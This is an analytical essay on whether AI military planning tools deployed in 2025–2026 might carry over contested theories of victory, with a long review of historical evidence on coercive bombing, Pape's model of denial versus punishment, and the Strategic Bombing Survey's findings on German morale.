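# Do AI Military Planning Tools Inherit Discredited Theories of Coercion and Victory?

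## Planning tools, theories of victory, and the argument to be tested

A military planning tool is software that helps a headquarters staff analyze a situation, draft plans, choose targets or simulate outcomes. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work since the Cold War. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and NATO gave their staffs tools built on language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

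For about a century, some airmen and politicians have expected bombing to break an enemy's morale, so that a population or an army stops resisting. Some people have also expected a state to collapse or give in once its leaders are dead. Much of the research on past wars contradicts both expectations, though scholars disagree about how far. If these ideas are common in the histories and doctrine (the official written guidance on how a military plans and fights) that an AI system learns from, the system might present them to planners as neutral analysis, but whether this happens is an open question.

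### From a political aim to a course of action

Commanders have staffs because no one person can absorb all the intelligence, supply figures and terrain details that bear on a decision. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how armies divide this work. Each staff section handles part of the information and keeps a "running estimate", its current judgment on its part of the problem, for the commander.

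Military staffs follow a fixed sequence to plan how to achieve a government's aims. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary of US doctrine, lists seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming of each one, comparison, approval, and the writing of the plan or order. A course of action is one of the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, the staff should also give the commander the probable outcomes, costs and risks of each candidate.

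In a hypothetical case, a neighbor's troops have seized an island, and the government wants it back. The staff might propose to land soldiers and retake it, to sink the supply ships until the garrison cannot hold out, to bomb power stations around the neighbor's capital until its government orders a withdrawal, or to kill the president who ordered the seizure. For the bombing option, planners can calculate how many aircraft they need, how many they will probably lose, and how long the power will stay off. Those calculations don't show whether the blackout would lead the neighbor's government to withdraw. The plan assumes that it would, which is a belief about politics that the staff may never write down.

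A theory of victory is a belief about how particular military actions will produce a desired political result. In *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, published in War on the Rocks, former Pentagon official Brad Roberts treats it as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behavior will change the other's. He points out that war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means, and that a strategist can match all three without stating the theory. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine criticizes Western doctrine as a whole more harshly, arguing that it assumes military events will produce political capitulation and that its users often leave the reasons unexplored.

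Military teachers know of remedies. Another essay in War on the Rocks recommends drawing the causal chain as a diagram, because prose lets a writer hint at causation without committing to it. *Reason for Victory* (2025), an article for officers in military education, has them state the theory behind a policy option, including its causal element, and then look for evidence for and against it.

A theory of victory can enter the planning process at several points. It may come with the political guidance, before staff work begins ("we will hit them until they come to the table"). Planners may supply it when they develop courses of action. It may also enter during wargaming, when someone has to decide how the enemy responds to each move. The entry point matters for judging software, because a tool that drafts a plan around a belief its users already held has not introduced that belief.

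### Coercion and brute force

The theory of victory matters more for coercion than for brute force. Brute force takes the objective directly, whatever the enemy decides. Coercion uses threats or limited force to make the opponent choose to comply, so its success depends on the opponent's decision. The two forms of coercion are deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from doing something, and compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for making an opponent do something, or stop and undo what it has already done.

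The Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 involved deterrence, compellence, and brute force. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia to deter an Iraqi attack there. The UN Security Council then tried to compel Iraq to leave Kuwait by threatening force if it had not left by January 15, 1991, but this failed. In February, coalition ground troops drove the Iraqi army out by brute force.

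Schelling argued that compellence is harder to achieve than deterrence, partly because a compelled government has to back down in public, whereas a deterred one can pretend that it never meant to attack. The two suspect expectations mostly concern compellence, since bombing a capital to break morale and killing a president to get a concession are both attempts to compel.

Even brute force can leave the political question unsettled. J. Boone Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, observes that Saddam Hussein could claim victory after 1991 despite a huge battlefield defeat, because regime survival had become Iraq's objective. A planning tool might have predicted every engagement of that war correctly and still been wrong about the political outcome.

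### Three kinds of planning tool, and what is in use

Language-model assistants take questions or documents and return prose, such as summaries, draft orders, and lists of courses of action with the advantages and risks of each. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and judged that, of these, the technology was ready for summarizing and generating text. They also noticed that its suggestions changed from one day to the next for no apparent reason. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the study describes an early stage of the technology.

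The largest deployment of such assistants is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives US military staff access to commercial models. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced it on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model (Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025)). MeriTalk reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the unclassified work that its ChatGPT version supports.

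Officials' figures for the use of GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026) gave a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Both figures are weak evidence about war plans because much of the use is office work. Mazol also announced that the department intends to put the same commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, which bears more directly on planning.

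In May 2025 the Army War College used an earlier assistant, Scale AI's language-model product Donovan, in a weeklong secret-level wargame. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that it guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason about geography. Engineers can fix such problems by connecting a model to a calculator and a map. An officer can check a movement table in minutes, but has no comparable way to check a prediction that strikes on the power grid will make a government negotiate.

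Data-fusion and targeting platforms combine sensor feeds, databases and intelligence reports into one picture, and they return locations, candidate targets and, increasingly, options for action. The main one is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a period that includes the US war on Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

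NATO's operational headquarters chose Maven for military planning in April 2025 (Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025)). On August 12, 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre, the alliance's training center in Norway, reported that the system had reached full technical capability on June 22 and that NATO's security board had cleared it for the classified network (*NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026)). More relevant here, according to the same announcement, the center used Maven in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate the scripting and responses of the opposing force. Rules or models that determine how an enemy responds contain part of a theory of victory, even if no one intended them to.

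The United States added Agent Network on June 25, 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Defense Department's AI site, ai.mil, describes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, stresses that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders make every decision. That safeguard does not cover the reasoning that determines which options commanders see.

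Simulations, the remaining kind of tool, take a plan and return a course of events, showing who moves where, what is lost and how the other side reacts. Deciding what effect an action has is called adjudication, and human umpires have traditionally done it, with or without tables and computer models. Physics and test data can largely determine whether a missile hits a ship, but not whether a bombed government negotiates, so a designer who needs the game to produce an answer will put in some rule.

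The US Air Force wants much more of this work to run on AI. In late 2025 it asked companies for systems in which software agents represent "every entity" in a wargame. On November 30, 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis division, said it would use the same tools to explore courses of action for both sides and that AI might help build personas of commanders. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). How a persona of a foreign leader responds to bombardment will depend on what its makers built into it or on its training text.

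Thunderforge, which combines drafting with simulation, comes closest of these programs to the work of a planning staff. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The unit wanted software that would draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, for tasks that included campaign development and strategic assessment (DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025)). Indo-Pacific Command planned to try it that summer in Pacific Sentry, its annual headquarters exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025)).

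By October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, described the technology as in use at both commands and repeated a claim that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same figure is in the title of a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and the digest does not identify the testers or their method. Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns mission analysis, the step before planners propose courses of action.

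### The argument in five premises

The worry that AI planning tools will repeat the old mistakes of air power is often stated as a single claim, but it has five premises.

1. Certain theories of victory, above all those that rely on morale collapse or on killing leaders, conflict with the historical record.
2. Military doctrine and historical writing contain those theories.
3. AI systems take them up, from training text, from documents that users supply, or from rules that designers write.
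4. The theories then shape what the systems produce: courses of action, target lists, simulated outcomes.
5. Those outputs shape the plans that commanders approve and forces carry out.

If all five premises are true, planning tools push armed forces toward plans that the evidence does not support. Someone who assigns each premise an 80% probability, given that the earlier ones are true, should assign only about 33% to all five being true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Any one premise could be false even if the other four are true.

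The historical record may be less one-sided than critics suppose. If bombing or the killing of leaders does bring concessions under conditions that planners can recognize, a tool's recommendation to use it under those conditions is sound.

Doctrine may contain a vaguer belief than the suspect theories. The complaint in Military Strategy Magazine is about a general faith that battlefield success produces political results, and an officer can hold that faith without believing that bombing a city makes its people revolt. Military writing also includes criticism of such theories. Wilcox and Pfaff, in the Army War College's journal, use the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet's claim that bombers could force a surrender without costly ground battles as an example of overselling.

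A model trained on such a mixed library might have learned the criticism along with the theory, or instead of it. Some software may contain little or no strategic theory. A program that only finds missile launchers in satellite images does not depend on any particular reason for destroying them, although the people who decided it should look for launchers had reasons in mind. Even if doctrine were free of a bad theory, a system could still pick it up from a commander's instructions.

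How a model explains a theory can also be a poor guide to what it recommends. It might explain Douhet's ideas fluently and never propose acting on them. Or it might accurately describe the evidence against bombing to break morale when a student asks, then draft such a campaign for a planner who asks for options to "break the enemy's will". A test of the model's knowledge would miss the second case.

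Finally, the tool's output may have no effect on the plan. Staffs rewrite drafts, and in a trial at Nellis Air Force Base an operator described the machine's courses of action as a starting point that experienced planners still had to finish. Political leaders may also have chosen the theory of victory before anyone opened the software, leaving the tool to fill in targets and timings. A plan and a model can therefore share an assumption without the plan having taken it from the model. Showing that it did would require knowing what the planners believed beforehand and what they would have ordered without the tool.

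## When military coercion works

Coercion succeeds when an opponent that could still fight decides to give in. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) gave the account of that decision that most later work on air power builds on or attacks. Pape asked why Japan conceded in 1945 and China in 1953, while Britain in 1940 and North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not. He concluded that non-nuclear bombing coerces a government by convincing it that its military plan will fail, and very rarely by making its civilians suffer. Pape uses "coercion" only for compellence and treats deterrence separately.

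### Pape's formula and the four strategies

Pape describes the choice facing the government under attack with an equation:

R = B p(B) − C p(C)

R is the value to that government of continuing to resist. B is the benefit it hopes to keep or gain by resisting, usually territory, and p(B) is the probability that resistance will secure it. C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the probability of suffering that cost. The government concedes when R falls below zero.

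A coercer can rarely change B, because a state's reasons for wanting a piece of territory, such as security or national feeling, change little during a war. That leaves the other three terms, and Pape matches a strategy to each. Decapitation, which the US Air Force colonel John Warden promoted around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, targets two of them at once.

| Strategy | Typical targets | Effect on the formula | Expected route to a concession |
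|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Cities, food, water, electricity | Raises C | The population revolts, or the government gives in to spare it |
| Risk | The same targets, struck lightly at first and then harder | Raises p(C) | The government gives in to avoid the damage still to come |
| Denial | Troops, supply lines, weapons plants | Lowers p(B) | The government sees that its military plan will fail |
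| Decapitation | Leaders, their communications, a few key economic sites | Raises C and lowers p(B) | New leaders concede, or the old ones lose control of the war |

Each row is a small theory of victory, with a causal step between the explosion and the political result.

Suppose the island that the hypothetical neighbor has seized is worth 100 units to its government (B), which thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping it. The government is 90% sure that it will be bombed, and it expects the bombing to do 30 units of damage (C). Then R = 100 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.9 = 80 − 27 = 53, and it keeps the island. If the coercer raises the damage from 30 units to 80, R = 80 − 72 = 8, so the government still has no reason to leave.

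Now suppose the coercer keeps the damage at 30 units but sinks the garrison's supply ships, so that the government puts its chances of winning at only 20%. Then R = 20 − 27 = −7, and the government gives up the island, although it could easily bear the same damage when it expected to win.

The more a government values the territory, the longer it will hold out. If the neighbor regards the island as part of its homeland, worth 300 units, then R is still 33 (60 − 27) after the ships are sunk, and the government will hold out until its chances fall below 9%. This fits Pape's observation that states very rarely surrender home territory under coercion.

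Pape also notes, outside the formula, that surrender can do harm beyond the loss of the territory. If the neighbor's president expects to lose power or be shot after conceding, and counts that as a loss of 50 units, then fighting on at −7 is better than conceding at −50. A coercer who demands a change of government, or who seems to want one whatever the target does, makes this problem worse.

The algebra doesn't favor denial over punishment, because enough punishment would also push R below zero (in the first version of the example, damage of about 89 units would be enough). Pape's case against punishment therefore depends on how much damage bombs do and how states respond to it. Conventional bombs do less harm than their users expect. Modern states at war have rarely lost more than 2% of their prewar population, and the bombing of Japan, the deadliest such campaign, killed about 900,000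 people out of 70 million by Pape's figures. Governments evacuate cities, ration, and find substitutes for what they lose. American surveys in Germany and Japan after their surrender found that bombing had left civilians resentful and apathetic but had produced very little organized opposition. Pape thinks nuclear weapons are different because no state could absorb the damage.

Pape compares two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson's campaign of 1965 to 1968 failed and Richard Nixon's in 1972 succeeded, although the military targets were nearly the same and the North's population had become less vulnerable by then. Pape attributes the difference to the North's strategy. Guerrillas need few supplies, so bombers had little to cut off in the 1960s. In 1972 the North was attempting a massive conventional offensive, which depended on fuel, ammunition and transport.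 The demands also mattered. The 1972 bombing led to a ceasefire agreement, signed in January 1973, but it could not make Hanoi withdraw from the parts of the South that its army held.

### What the air campaigns show

Pape tested the theory on 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. He counted these as 40 cases because circumstances changed during some of them. To qualify, a campaign had to involve a demand for something important, a target that could still resist, and a threat that the target demonstrably understood. These rules exclude, for example, Britain's bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934 to collect a $500 fine.

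Pape rated civilian and military vulnerability in each case. Civilian vulnerability counted as high if 1% or more of the population might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability counted as high if the target could not be sure of taking or holding the territory even with extra military effort. He counted coercion as successful if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

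Coercion succeeded in 14 of 17 cases (82%) where military vulnerability was high or very high, and in 2 of 23 (9%) where it was lower. Civilian vulnerability made much less difference, with 8 successes in 16 cases where it was high and 8 in 24 where it was not. That gap comes from four nuclear cases, all successes. Without them, the success rate is 33% whether or not civilians were highly vulnerable. Among the 36 conventional cases, coercion succeeded in 12 of the 15 where military vulnerability was high and in none of the 21 where it was not.

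These numbers also give a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. A third of the conventional bombing campaigns in Pape's list succeeded (12 of 36). A planner who knows only that a state intends to bomb another over something important could start by estimating about a one-in-three chance of success, then raise or lower that estimate substantially depending on the target's military position.

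Pape reports that the theory predicts 37 of the 40 outcomes and that coin flips would do as well less than once in a thousand tries. Coin flips are too easy a standard, because most of the cases were failures and predicting failure every time would get 24 of 40 right. The test also includes Japan and Vietnam, the cases from which Pape developed the theory. About a third of the cases come from the Second World War and the crises just before it, so they are hardly independent of one another. Pape also rated the vulnerabilities knowing how each war had ended. Any resulting bias would probably favor the theory, because it is easy to describe a state that surrendered as having been militarily hopeless.

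Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter partly checked Pape's findings in 2001 with *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* They extended the period to 1999 and used probit analysis, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Greater military vulnerability made success more likely, but they detected no effect from greater civilian vulnerability. This is the strongest support for Pape's main comparison, because they analyzed several influences together instead of two at a time. Still, a study of a few dozen varied wars could miss a modest effect of civilian suffering.

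Pape's list also shows less about aircraft than its title might suggest because, as he acknowledges, other forces were fighting in many of the successes. Soviet troops were fighting in Finland in 1940, German troops in the Netherlands that year, and Allied troops in Italy in 1943. The pattern shows that governments give in when they are losing, whether to aircraft or to other forces. In a later article for the Air Force journal *Æther*, Pape argues that air power can sometimes do most of the work that ground forces used to do, but that its critical contribution is attacking troops in the field, which matters more than strategic bombing of political and economic centers.

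The pattern also does not carry over neatly to wars against insurgents. *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Papadogeorgou, 2025) used declassified records of airstrikes in Vietnam and Afghanistan, analyzing the exact place and time of each strike instead of averaging over districts and months. The bombing moved insurgent violence elsewhere without reducing it, and retaliation typically appeared about a week later. Civilian harm did not explain the retaliation, which casts doubt on the popular idea that insurgents strike back mainly to avenge dead civilians. The study examined insurgent attacks rather than government concessions, so it neither confirms nor refutes Pape's claims about states, but it fits the expectation that guerrillas are hard to coerce from the air.

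### Threats that worked before the bombing

A list of bombing campaigns can make coercion look weaker than it is, because governments that give in early may never appear on it. Scholars call this a selection effect. Suppose a strong state threatens to bomb 100 governments. Sixty concede at once, the state bombs the other 40, and ten of those concede later. A study of the 40 bombing campaigns would report a success rate of 25%, although threats and bombing together had worked in 70 of the 100 cases.

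Pape's list is partly protected from selection bias because it includes some concessions to threats alone, such as Britain and France giving way to Germany over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Selection could still distort the comparison between strategies. If threats against cities often bring quick concessions while threats against armies usually have to be carried out, the punishment cases that reach bombing will involve unusually stubborn governments, which would make punishment look less effective than it is. Pape notes a possible distortion in the opposite direction, since the rule against ambiguous threats may exclude many weak threats against civilians and so make such threats look more effective than they are.

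Todd Sechser, another political scientist, studied threats instead of attacks. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) describes Sechser's dataset of 210 cases in which one state demanded a change from another and backed the demand with a military threat. About 41% succeeded. In theory, compellence is harder than deterrence, and an earlier study by Walter Petersen, which Pape cites, found success rates of 24% for compellent threats and 63% for deterrent ones. That gap disappeared once Petersen allowed for the losses each side expected from a war.

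Sechser's figure does not show whether bombing cities works. The dataset includes threats of invasion and naval demonstrations, and the success rate combines threats to punish with threats to deny. It also has its own selection effect, because leaders make threats only where they see some chance of success. Pape's one-third and Sechser's two-fifths measure different things, and a planner who quotes either one should say what it measures.

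However, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), in which Sechser used the dataset, argued that powerful states' threats against much weaker ones often fail because the weak state fears that a concession will bring further demands. In Pape's formula, conceding then has a future cost that grows with the coercer's power. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2013 that nuclear-armed states' compellent threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This is hard to reconcile with Pape's belief in nuclear coercion, which rests on four cases, although few of the threats in the newer study clearly raised the prospect of a nuclear attack.

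Leaders' reasons for choosing to bomb are another source of selection. Hy Rothstein, in the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (November 3, 2026), observes that air power has made coercion more attractive, especially to rich democracies that worry about casualties, because they see bombing as cheap and as requiring little commitment. If so, governments will often bomb when they do not care enough to fight on the ground, and the target may notice. Pape similarly argues that when coercers escalate gradually, as risk strategies require, targets tend to read the restraint as a sign that the coercer's politics will not allow more. Some apparent failures of bombing may therefore reflect the coercer's weak commitment, though the practical advice for a weakly committed government is much the same.

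### What counts as success

Critics of Pape's coding object that it forces messy wars into two categories, success and failure. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, use Iraq in 1991 as an example. By the end of the air campaign, Iraq was willing to leave Kuwait on terms fairly favorable to the United States, so one can call the bombing a success, as Pape does. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein calls it a failure because the aim was to get Iraq out without a ground war, and a ground war followed. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to opposite codings.

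Yes-or-no coding also obscures a difference that matters to planners, because it puts an attack that hardens the enemy's resolve or widens the war in the same category as one that changes nothing. Byman and Waxman propose asking how much using additional force raised or lowered the probability that the opponent would comply, given the other pressures on it. They also object to studying air power in isolation. Pape, for example, credits the threat of atomic attack for the Korean armistice of 1953, but heavy conventional bombing may have made that threat more believable.

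This is a better question than Pape's, but much harder to answer. Researchers would need to know what the opposing leaders believed before and after each escalation, and those records are often closed or do not exist. Byman and Waxman recognize that scholars classify cases as either success or failure largely because they want enough cases to compare. Pape also grades successes to some extent, treating surrender long before defeat as an outstanding success and surrender just before it as a minor one.

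The finding that denial works better than punishment is less sensitive to how cases are coded than the exact success rates are. Suppose a skeptic counts Iraq in 1991 as a failure and also stops counting Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940 as successes, on the ground that the German army simply conquered them. The success rate for denial then falls from 80% to 60%, or 9 of the 15 cases where military vulnerability was high, but conventional coercion still succeeds in none of the 21 other cases.

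Germany in 1945 is the most awkward case for denial. According to an essay from Air University, the US Air Force's professional education center, Germany had many chances to surrender but did so only after the Red Army held Berlin. Pape's theory predicts an earlier concession because Germany's military position was hopeless, and Pape lists the case as one of three misses. Germans had reason to fear what the victors, above all the Soviet Union, would do to them, which may explain the delay. But if a theorist can add the expected harm from surrender after every failure, the theory becomes impossible to refute. An estimate of that harm is useful in planning only if planners make it before the bombing.

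The small number of cases also leads some historians to distrust generalizing from them. A companion essay in the Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?* warns that generalizations are "at least as likely to mislead as to enlighten us". This is a fair warning against applying an average to a particular war without examining that war. But it is a weak reason to ignore the average, because a planner who predicts that a blackout will bring concessions is already relying on a generalization, probably one drawn from fewer cases.

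### Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days over its treatment of the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. On June 9 the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted terms that ended Serbian control of the province. NATO had sent in no ground troops and lost nobody in combat. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, called it a victory for air power. The military historian John Keegan, who had been a doubter, conceded that air power had won.

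Byman and Waxman examine five explanations and judge that three mattered most: the bombing of bridges, factories, electricity and other strategic targets inside Serbia, which threatened the regime's hold on power; the prospect of a NATO invasion; and Serbia's failure to split the alliance or win real support from Russia. They judge that attacks by the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian insurgent group, mattered less, and that damage to Serbian forces in the field mattered only marginally.

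This ranking is a problem for Pape's denial theory. If destroying Serbian forces in Kosovo mattered little, then denial in the narrow sense of beating an army from the air doesn't explain the outcome. Others still explain it as denial by stressing the threat of invasion. Responsible Statecraft, for example, holds that the bombing became coercive only once Serbian troops were in growing danger and an invasion looked plausible. A government that expects to lose the province to a ground army has lost confidence in its military plan, even if its tanks are intact. But then almost any outcome with an army in the background could count as denial.

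Kosovo also does not support the belief that civilians under bombing will bring down their government. According to Byman and Waxman, strikes on strategic targets seldom cause unrest, and attempts to cause it often backfire, but leaders still fear unrest and act on that fear. Milosevic may have conceded to prevent a revolt that had not happened. This is a more modest mechanism than morale collapse, and it depends on how much a ruler fears revolt, which is hard for outsiders to estimate.

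The evidence about why the Serbs withdrew is thin in any case. When asked, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, answered, "You'll have to ask Milosevic, and he'll never tell you." How far the bombing succeeded is also open to dispute. While NATO bombed, Serbian forces drove out nearly a million Kosovar Albanians and killed thousands, the kind of violence the bombing was supposed to stop. The Strategy Bridge's *Positive Objectives, Maximum Leverage* (2019), an article favorable to the air campaign, argues that air forces do well when told to achieve a physical change, such as destroying a set of targets, and badly when told to prevent something or to demonstrate "seriousness". One of the US government's stated goals at the outset was to demonstrate the seriousness of NATO's opposition to aggression.

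### Discredited claims and contested ones

Defenders of coercive air power often claim less than their critics suppose. Warden wrote in 1995 that most states will make the desired concessions when an attacker cripples their electricity supply, "unless the stakes in the war are very high". Pape's list includes only demands for something important, so much of it falls under that exception. Warden could therefore be right about minor disputes and Pape about major ones. Pape objects that planners forget the exception. According to him, American planners added Iraqi power plants to the target list in August 1990 partly because the defense community did not remember that such attacks had failed in Korea and Vietnam.

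The word "discredited" fits the claim that conventional bombing of civilians or their infrastructure will, by itself, probably make a government give up something it values highly. Pape's data contain no clear example of this, and Horowitz and Reiter found no support for it when they examined civilian vulnerability. Byman and Waxman, who think critics underrate air power, also reject the idea that bombing alone can compel states to yield on key interests. The US Air Force, which has the most to gain from the claim, no longer makes it. Its August 2025 doctrine states that strategic attack alone "is not likely to achieve the desired outcomes", as Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (August 2026) notes.

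The claim that bombing never coerces is also wrong. A third of Pape's conventional cases were successes, and the target conceded in most of the cases where it was already in serious military trouble. A planning tool would have fairly good evidence for recommending air attacks on an exposed invading army, combined with a limited demand.

Much else about coercion remains contested. Punishing civilians may add to coercion when other pressures are already strong, though Kosovo is only suggestive evidence of this. Gradual escalation has a poor reputation because of Vietnam, but Pape's statistical test combined it with punishment, so the test does not show how well it works on its own. Some air officers think it worked in NATO's operations over Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. Small rockets and drones may also coerce without denial. A Brookings discussion of how aerospace weapons affect leaders in the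 target state considered the argument that a state unable to stop such attacks may offer political concessions out of fear, even if the weapons do little military harm.

The claim that denial works better than other coercive strategies is well supported for conventional wars between states, though the best evidence for it comes from Pape's own coding of the cases. Whether decapitation works remains an open question, because Pape's campaigns include too few real attempts to judge it and the studies of leaders' deaths draw on other evidence.

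## Morale collapse, and earlier planning models that assumed it

The strategy Pape calls punishment depends on some mechanism by which civilian suffering makes a government concede. Airmen have most often proposed morale collapse, a phrase that covers three different events. In a revolt, civilians turn on their government and make it seek peace. In a work stoppage, civilians stop producing but don't turn on the government, and the army eventually runs short of weapons. In a unit break, soldiers stop fighting before the enemy has destroyed them.

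Suppose a coercer bombs the capital of the neighbor that seized the island. A revolt would remove the president who ordered the seizure. A work stoppage would idle the shipyards, which matters only if the war lasts long enough for the garrison to need new ships. Neither has much to do with whether the soldiers on the island will hold their trenches. A planner who writes that the enemy's will is close to breaking could mean that a revolt, a work stoppage, or a collapse among the soldiers is near, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

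### Douhet and Trenchard

Giulio Douhet gave the revolt theory its best-known form in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He thought no defense could stop a fleet of bombers, which would drop explosives, incendiaries and poison gas on cities while armies and navies merely held the enemy in place. He expected people to soon rise up and demand peace out of an instinct for self-preservation. He considered this humane, because a short war would kill fewer people than a long one.

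Hugh Trenchard, who commanded Britain's long-range bomber force in 1918 and ran the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, wrote after the war that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. He had no measurements to support this ratio. In a 1928 memorandum he rejected bombing a city solely to terrorize its people, but defended terrorizing munitions workers into staying away from work. One can check whether bombing keeps workers away by looking at factory attendance records. Douhet's theory that bombing makes a population revolt is harder to refute, since people who haven't revolted might still do so after the next raid.

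Both men extrapolated from very little evidence. German airships raided Britain 51 times during the First World War and killed 557 people. The raids hardly slowed production, though they alarmed the public and tied down twelve squadrons and more than 10,000 men in air defense. Between the wars, British officials multiplied the number of deaths per ton of bombs by the much larger tonnage they expected in the next war. Bombing in Spain and China in the 1930s did not bring the predicted collapse. After the German raids on Britain in 1940 and 1941, British planners came to hope that bombing would halt work rather than provoke revolt, because destroying workers' housing seemed to disrupt production more than attacking the factories did.

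### What bombing did to morale in Germany and Japan

In November 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey, a staff of civilians and soldiers who followed the Allied armies into Germany to find out what bombing had achieved. Its morale division interviewed 3,711 German civilians in 34 communities in June and July 1945. Some communities had not been bombed, and others had received almost 50,000 tons of bombs. One questionnaire asked people in bombed towns directly about the raids. The other asked about the war in general and raised bombing only near the end, to avoid suggesting answers. The staff also analyzed 2,200 captured letters and the secret morale reports that local agents had written for Nazi officials.

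*The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (United States Strategic Bombing Survey, 1947) found that bombing depressed Germans but was not the main reason they gave up hope of winning. About 91% named bombing as the hardest part of the war for civilians. By the beginning of 1944, about three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. When interviewers asked why, 48% cited military reverses, 24% Allied superiority and 15% air raids.

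Investigators also sorted the towns by the weight of bombs that had fallen on them, to see whether more bombing did more to morale.

| Towns | Average tons of bombs | Willing to accept unconditional surrender | Believed leaders wanted what was best for them | Listened to Allied radio | Days off work in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbombed | 0 | 51% | 62% | 27% | 17 |
| Lightly bombed | 500 | 54% | 52% | 38% | 22 |
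| Moderately bombed | 6,100 | 59% | 44% | 35% | 21 |
| Heavily bombed | 30,000 | 59% | 48% | 36% | 24 |

Every measure shows lower morale in towns that received about 500 tons of bombs than in unbombed towns, but heavier bombing had little further effect. The most heavily bombed towns received about sixty times as much as the lightly bombed ones, yet willingness to surrender was only five points higher. The investigators suggested that heavy bombing made people apathetic, which suited a police state, and that those with the lowest morale had left the worst-hit cities.

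Comparing bombed and unbombed towns is an imperfect test, with errors in both directions. Residents of unbombed towns heard the sirens and took in evacuees, and 88% of them also called bombing the worst hardship, so the difference between towns understates bombing's total effect. But hostility to the Nazis was already stronger among workers in the big industrial cities that the Allies bombed most, which makes bombing look more effective than it was. Germans who answered an occupying power's questions in mid-1945 also had some reason to say they had wanted to surrender.

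No revolt like the one Douhet predicted took place. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offense, and fear, habit and nationalism kept most of the others at work. The investigators questioned 58 industrial representatives in five heavily bombed cities, and four could name a specific act of sabotage. In the last months, low morale did lead to behavior that endangered the war effort, but by then Germany was losing its own territory and its administration was in chaos.

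The evidence for the stoppage theory was stronger. Absenteeism approached 20% of scheduled hours in the last year of the war, more than double the wartime British and American rates. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that extra absences and slower work reduced labor by at least about 25% in the final six to eight months. However, much of this evidence came from plant managers' impressions after the surrender, and the investigators could not separate the effects of low morale from those of lost sleep, wrecked trams and ruined homes. The cause matters a great deal to a planner who expects bombing to produce a political result, though it may not matter to one who only wants to reduce output.

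The results also counted against the opposite belief, that bombing makes people fight harder. About half of the respondents did not blame the Allies for the raids, and people tended to direct their anger at the Nazi leadership. The investigators even thought that lighter raids over many more towns would have hurt morale more, with an effect that was "perhaps even crucial". Critics of morale bombing often cite this study, but it also contains a recommendation for making such bombing more effective. That recommendation is speculative, and since low morale rarely led to action, a further fall might have changed little.

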